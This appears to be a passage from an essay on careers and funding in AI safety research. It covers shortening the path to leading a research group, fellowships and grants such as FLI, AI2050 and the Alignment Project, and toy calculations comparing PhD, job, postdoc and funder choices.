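An experiment could give the same agents and budget to three groups of projects on open safety questions. Experienced leads would direct the first group, new PhDs would direct the second, and the agents would run the third by themselves. Experts would grade the results without knowing who had directed each project, and the researchers would repeat the experiment with each new generation of models.

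As the models improve, the advantage of projects with an experienced lead should grow if AI is a complement and shrink if it is becoming a substitute. The difference between the experienced leads and the new PhDs would show someone deciding whether to wait how much the additional years of preparation are worth.

Chen and colleagues have done part of this with their 60 runs. On tasks with a clear score, starting from a human idea gave no advantage, which fits the substitute model, though they tested only one AI model and people couldn't intervene later. Kirgis and colleagues showed that agents do badly on open questions when left alone, but didn't test how much better the same agents would do under a good lead. They could test this with a fairly small experiment, repeating one of their questions and letting an experienced researcher redirect the agent for an hour a day.

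The job market will be a poor early sign. If Sohl-Dickstein is right, salaries and job offers for leads will rise until shortly before they collapse. A better sign is the share of tasks in which people have to step in, which OpenAI has started to measure. But that share can fall either because the agents have improved or because people have stopped checking their work. To tell which, a company could have experts regularly grade a random sample of the unchecked work.

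## Ways to shorten the time to leadership

If AI agents first make research leads more valuable and later replace them, people who are ready to lead early in that period gain the most. Most ways to become a lead sooner save between a few months and two years. Leaving a PhD can save more, and a funder can avoid the wait by recruiting professors who already run research groups.

### Supervising others during the PhD

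A doctoral student can reduce her time from PhD to leadership to zero if, before she graduates, she leads a project that someone else works on. She needs her own research question, an intern or master's student to work on it, and an advisor who lets her make the decisions. Leading the project takes time away from her thesis. Five hours of a fifty-hour week for two years add up to about two and a half months of full-time work.

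The main argument for having a student supervise a junior researcher is that a student who directs two projects finds out twice as often whether her ideas were good. But if her judgement is weak, the junior may lose half a year on a bad question. Nobody may notice, because the advisor assumes the student is supervising and the junior assumes the advisor approved the plan. An advisor can prevent most of this by hearing the plan before work starts and checking the results once a month.

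### Graduating early

Finishing a PhD a few months early usually saves no time for someone who wants a faculty post, because departments hire once a year for an autumn start. Finishing early enough to enter the previous hiring round saves twelve months. Someone joining a company can start a month earlier for each month saved on the PhD.

The main drawback of graduating early is having fewer papers, and a student who gives up a year of publishing may need a postdoc to make up for it. She also gives up what may be the freest year of the doctorate. Graduating early makes most sense for someone who already has a job offer and would have more freedom or better colleagues there.

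### Leaving the PhD for a lead role

An American PhD takes a median of 5.7 years, so someone who leaves after two spends 3.7 fewer years in it. Chughtai (2024) argues in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* that starting a PhD doesn't commit anyone to six years, because students can leave if it goes badly or a better opportunity appears. He therefore recommends that junior safety researchers apply if they have no firm plans, even when they aren't sure they want a PhD. He was unsure himself when he applied, received a few good offers and became more convinced over the following year, but wrote that he might still not start.

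Chughtai cautions that leaving may upset the advisor and harm the wider safety community. He doesn't say how, but a professor who can admit only one student this year, and loses that safety researcher to a company after eighteen months, may choose someone from another subject next time. He adds that the problem isn't specific to people who care about safety and is more common among very independent people. He recommends telling a prospective advisor early about any doubts over starting.

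Leaving a PhD is also easier than returning to one, because students can leave in any month but American universities generally admit new ones only once a year. According to Chughtai, a PhD is a prerequisite for running a university group, and government agencies care more about degrees than small start-ups do. An international student in the United States who leaves for a job may need a new visa before starting it.

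Changing jobs doesn't shorten the time to leadership if the new post is a lead role only in name. A short fellowship is a way to test a move with a smaller commitment than resigning. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), OpenAI's programme runs from September 2026 to February 2027, pays a stipend, provides computing and mentoring, and requires no particular degree. Fellows must produce something substantial, such as a paper or dataset. They don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems, so the fellowship shows them little of what leading a team inside the company is like.

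### Skipping the postdoc, or taking one with a budget

Going straight from a PhD to a faculty post saves the one to three years that a postdoc typically takes. The evidence on whether a postdoc improves someone's chances is mixed, as described earlier, and a strong candidate may gain little from one. A candidate who applies too soon and is rejected loses a hiring round, but being hired too soon may be worse, because she has to choose projects for several students before she has had much practice choosing her own.

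A postdoctoral fellowship with its own budget can let a researcher lead a first project sooner, though it doesn't bring forward a faculty post. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, has run the best-known scheme of this kind in AI safety. Fellows at American, British and Canadian universities receive $80,000 a year and a $10,000 fund for travel, computing and other research costs, according to FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. The award lasts up to three years, according to the University at Albany's *The Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*.

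These terms give a fellow a lot of freedom but nobody to direct. The research fund can't pay for an assistant, so she depends on students from the host group. Harvard University's page *Future of Life Institute* explains that applicants need a mentor, typically a professor, who commits in writing to supporting their research. She can lead a project in the first year if the mentor lets two interested students work with her, but if the mentor is busy and the students have other work, she has an independent salary and little help with her research.

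FLI also requires fellows who join Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI within two years of the fellowship to give half of their gross pay to charity. At the 2023 median starting salary in industry, $170,000, that would be $85,000 a year.

Schmidt Science Fellows, another postdoctoral award, could suit a physicist or biologist who wants to move into AI safety, though it isn't specific to that field. It pays $110,000 a year for up to two years, according to Boston University. Fellows must be nominated and must change discipline. Those starting in July or October 2027 must receive their PhD between May 2026 and June 2027.

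### Leading a group at an institute

Becoming a group leader at a European research institute takes about as long after the PhD as the fastest faculty appointments. It may also save part of the year after appointment, because institutes that employ doctoral students on a salary can often hire them outside a yearly admissions round. However, many of these posts are fixed-term, so a group leader may have to look for another job while their first students are still halfway through their doctorates.

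Such leaders can win outside funding. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reported in October 2026 that two independent group leaders who work on AI safety at its Tübingen institute, Maksym Andriushchenko and Sahar Abdelnabi, had won early-career fellowships from Schmidt Sciences. Andriushchenko already had his grant from Coefficient Giving. We can't tell from two winners how often group leaders' applications fail.

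### Start-up money for new faculty

A new professor who starts with enough money can hire a postdoc or engineer immediately, which can save up to a year of waiting for the first doctoral student. The money can also save time on grant applications. But a professor who hires four people in the first semester has little time for any of them, and may pay them to work on an agenda she would have dropped after a few months' thought.

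Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme is the largest regular source of such money among those described here, although only part of the work it funds is safety research. In 2026 it chose 22 early-career and six senior fellows, who will share up to $16 million over three years (Kohlhaas, 2026, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*). That averages up to about $570,000 each, but senior fellows may receive more than early-career fellows. Early-career fellows in the 2023 cohort could get up to $300,000 over two years, according to Schmidt Sciences.

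Researchers can't apply for an AI2050 early-career fellowship. Schmidt Sciences selects fellows by closed nomination from postdocs and researchers who don't yet have tenure, according to its *Fellows Community*. Of the 21 early-career fellows chosen in 2025, 15 were assistant professors and three were about to become one. One of those three, Zongyi Li, was still a postdoc at MIT, according to MIT News' *MIT affiliates named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*. The money therefore mostly helps people who have already secured a faculty post to build a group. Heads of non-profits can also receive it, as Dan Hendrycks did in 2023 and Adam Gleave in 2025.

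The published outcomes are hard to interpret. Schmidt Sciences (2025) reports that its fellows produced more than 100 papers and posters in one year and received several honours. But it doesn't compare the fellows with similar researchers who didn't get the fellowship, and people with new posts at Stanford or Princeton would have published a lot anyway.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds particular projects, and new professors can use the grants to pay staff. The institute reports in *The Alignment Project* that the first round totals over £27 million for more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000, with grants between £50,000 and £1 million. In February 2026, the British government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute has since closed applications and considers a similar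 programme in 2026 unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The UK AI Security Institute's payment terms could be a problem for a group with no reserves. According to its *How to apply*, the institute pays monthly in arrears after recipients report on milestones, and makes one payment in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can usually cover salaries until the money arrives, but a three-person non-profit may not be able to.

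| Scheme | Who can receive it | Size | Position in late 2026 | Outcomes on the funder's pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI postdoctoral fellowship | Postdocs with a mentor | $80,000 a year, plus a $10,000 research fund | Paused, with no date for a return | Four fellows listed; "No results to show yet" |
| AI2050 early-career fellowship | Postdocs and researchers without tenure | Up to $300,000 over two years in 2023; now lasts three years | 2026 fellows chosen; nomination only | Papers and honours, with no comparison group |
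| Alignment Project | Teams at universities, companies and non-profits | £50,000 to £1 million | Closed | None; recipients report when projects end |

Coefficient Giving is harder to put in such a table. In March 2026, UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) relayed Coefficient Giving's invitation for letters of interest from people wanting to build up the field, including by bringing in new talent. Andriushchenko's grant shows that a new group leader can get a large sum from this funder, but one grant doesn't establish what others can expect.

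A new PhD therefore can't count on any of the three schemes in the table for 2027. Smaller offers can fill part of the gap. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered grants, computing and office space in San Francisco or Berlin to people who applied by 31 October. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service, which help a group that lacks computing power but don't cover salaries.

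### Recruiting professors from related fields

A funder can get research leads fastest by paying established professors to move part of their groups into safety research. These professors already have students, equipment and supervision experience, so the funder doesn't have to wait for someone to finish a PhD and then spend two or three years getting to a first group. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity among the fields in the Alignment Project.

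The project's first call opened on 30 July 2025, with funding decisions planned for November, less than four months later. Shortlisted applicants spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, and recipients can also discuss their work with an alignment expert. This support addresses the most likely weakness of established professors, who may know how to run a group but not which safety problems matter. For example, a cryptographer could prove a theorem about a system that nobody would build.

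The other danger is that a professor may describe existing work as safety research to win the grant, assign one student to the new project, and return to the old subject when the money ends. The Alignment Project's results should eventually provide some evidence on how often this happens. A funder could compare the share of each group's papers that concern safety before the grant with the share two years after it ends.

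### An applicant who would start in 2027

The values in the next three decisions are invented. A year's work by a junior contributor counts as 1 unit, by an experienced contributor as 2, and by a lead as 3. As in the earlier waiting formula, research loses its value when advanced AI arrives, which has the same chance of happening each year.

An applicant can take a job as a junior contributor and become an experienced one after five years. Or they can do a six-year PhD, producing research worth half a unit a year, then work as an experienced contributor for two years before becoming a lead.

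If the half-life is three years, he can expect about 4.3 useful years. If he takes the job, 2.96 of these fall in the first five years and 1.36 later, which gives 2.96 × 1 + 1.36 × 2 = 5.7 units. If he does the PhD, 3.25 fall during the degree, 0.40 in the next two years and 0.68 after he becomes a lead, which gives 3.25 × ½ + 0.40 × 2 + 0.68 × 3 = 4.5 units.

| Choice | Half-life 3 years | Half-life 10 years |
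|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 5.7 | 24.6 |
| Finish the PhD | 4.5 | 29.8 |
| Leave the PhD for the same job after two years | 4.9 | 23.7 |

The last row assumes that the student's two years of study count as experience. With a half-life of three years, leaving recovers only about a third of what he lost by not taking the job at the start. Chughtai's option is worth more if a better job appears. If the student has a 27% chance of being offered a leadership role after two years, and would never have received that offer in the ordinary job, the two routes are equally good.

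With a half-life of ten years, the PhD is the better choice only if he has at least a 38% chance of becoming a lead afterwards, assuming he otherwise stays an experienced contributor. With a half-life of three years, it is better only if his doctoral research is worth at least 88% as much as the job. This is possible with a good safety advisor and no long period of unrelated courses.

If he thinks the two half-lives are equally likely, the PhD's value is 17.1, compared with 15.2 for the alternative. If he also learns after two years which half-life is right, and leaves if it is the short one, that value rises only to 17.3, so being able to leave isn't a strong reason to start.

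He can apply before settling this. Chughtai estimates that applications take a few days to a few weeks, and he would lose about 0.04 units by spending two weeks on them. With a half-life of ten years, even a 10% chance of a place is worth about 0.5 units. With a half-life of three years, applying is worthwhile only if he might get an unusually good place or his other plans might fall through.

### A 2027 graduate with two offers

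A new PhD can join a company as an experienced contributor, with a 40% chance of leading a team after two years, or take a postdoc, with some chance of a faculty post and her first students after three years. Her research until then is worth 2 units a year in either place. If she doesn't become a lead, she continues as an experienced contributor.

| Choice | Half-life 3 years | Half-life 10 years |
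|---|---|---|
| Company, 40% chance of leading after two years | 9.7 | 33.9 |
| Postdoc, 40% chance of a group after three years | 9.5 | 33.5 |
| Postdoc, 50% chance of a group after three years | 9.7 | 34.7 |
| Postdoc who leads from the start, 40% chance of a group after three years | 11.7 | 36.2 |

If the company and the postdoc are equally likely to lead to a group, the company is very slightly better. To make up for its extra year, the postdoc needs a 50% chance of leading to a group if the half-life is three years, and a 43% chance if it is ten. The forecast matters less here than in the applicant's case because the two routes differ by only one year.

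The work she can do in the first three years matters more. A postdoc in which she directs other people's research from the start beats the company job under both half-lives. So would a company job that let her lead a project straight away, so she should ask both employers who would choose her first project and who would work on it with her. She should also check the 40%, which is generous for an ordinary contributor, since the average contributor in the earlier example of a growing field had a 12% chance of promotion within two years.

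These figures leave out pay. A postdoc on $80,000 earns $90,000 a year less than the 2023 median starting salary in industry, which could determine the choice for someone with debts or children.

### A funder with $2.4 million

According to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, FLI's PhD fellowship covers five years of tuition and fees, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, and $10,000 for research costs. If the $10,000 is yearly and tuition and fees come to $30,000 a year, one student costs up to $400,000. For $2.4 million, the funder could support six students at that cost or give eight new professors $300,000 each.

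Suppose half of the students stay in safety after six years and produce an average of 2.4 units a year, and the other half produce nothing for safety. Each professor produces 3 units a year, and the award redirects some share of that from another subject to safety. After three years, half of the professors go back to their old subject and the rest continue.

| Use of $2.4 million | Half-life 3 years | Half-life 10 years |
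|---|---|---|
| Six doctoral students | 17.5 | 83.3 |
| Eight professors, 20% of work redirected | 15.6 | 41.1 |
| Eight professors, 30% redirected | 23.4 | 61.7 |
| Eight professors, 50% redirected | 39.0 | 102.8 |

The professors are the better choice if the award redirects more than 22.5% of their work, assuming a half-life of three years, or more than 40.5%, assuming a half-life of ten. An award of $300,000 covers one student's costs for just under four years. That might redirect only a fifth of the work in an established group of five students. It could redirect half in a new group of two, though a professor whose students haven't arrived yet will produce less than 3 units in the first year.

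The answer also depends on what the students would have done without the money. If half of them would have found other support for the same research, the value of the stipends halves, and so do the shares that the professors need to redirect. Stipends may be more useful than usual at the moment because a shortage of money is limiting admissions. The calculation leaves out the safety researchers that the professors would train. Including them would favour the professors, particularly at the longer half-life.

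It also treats students and professors as separate things to fund, although each needs the other. Six funded students won't learn much about choosing safety questions if the only available advisors work on something else, and a new professor without students has nobody to direct. One professor and one student together cost $700,000, so the funder could pay for three pairs and a fourth professor.
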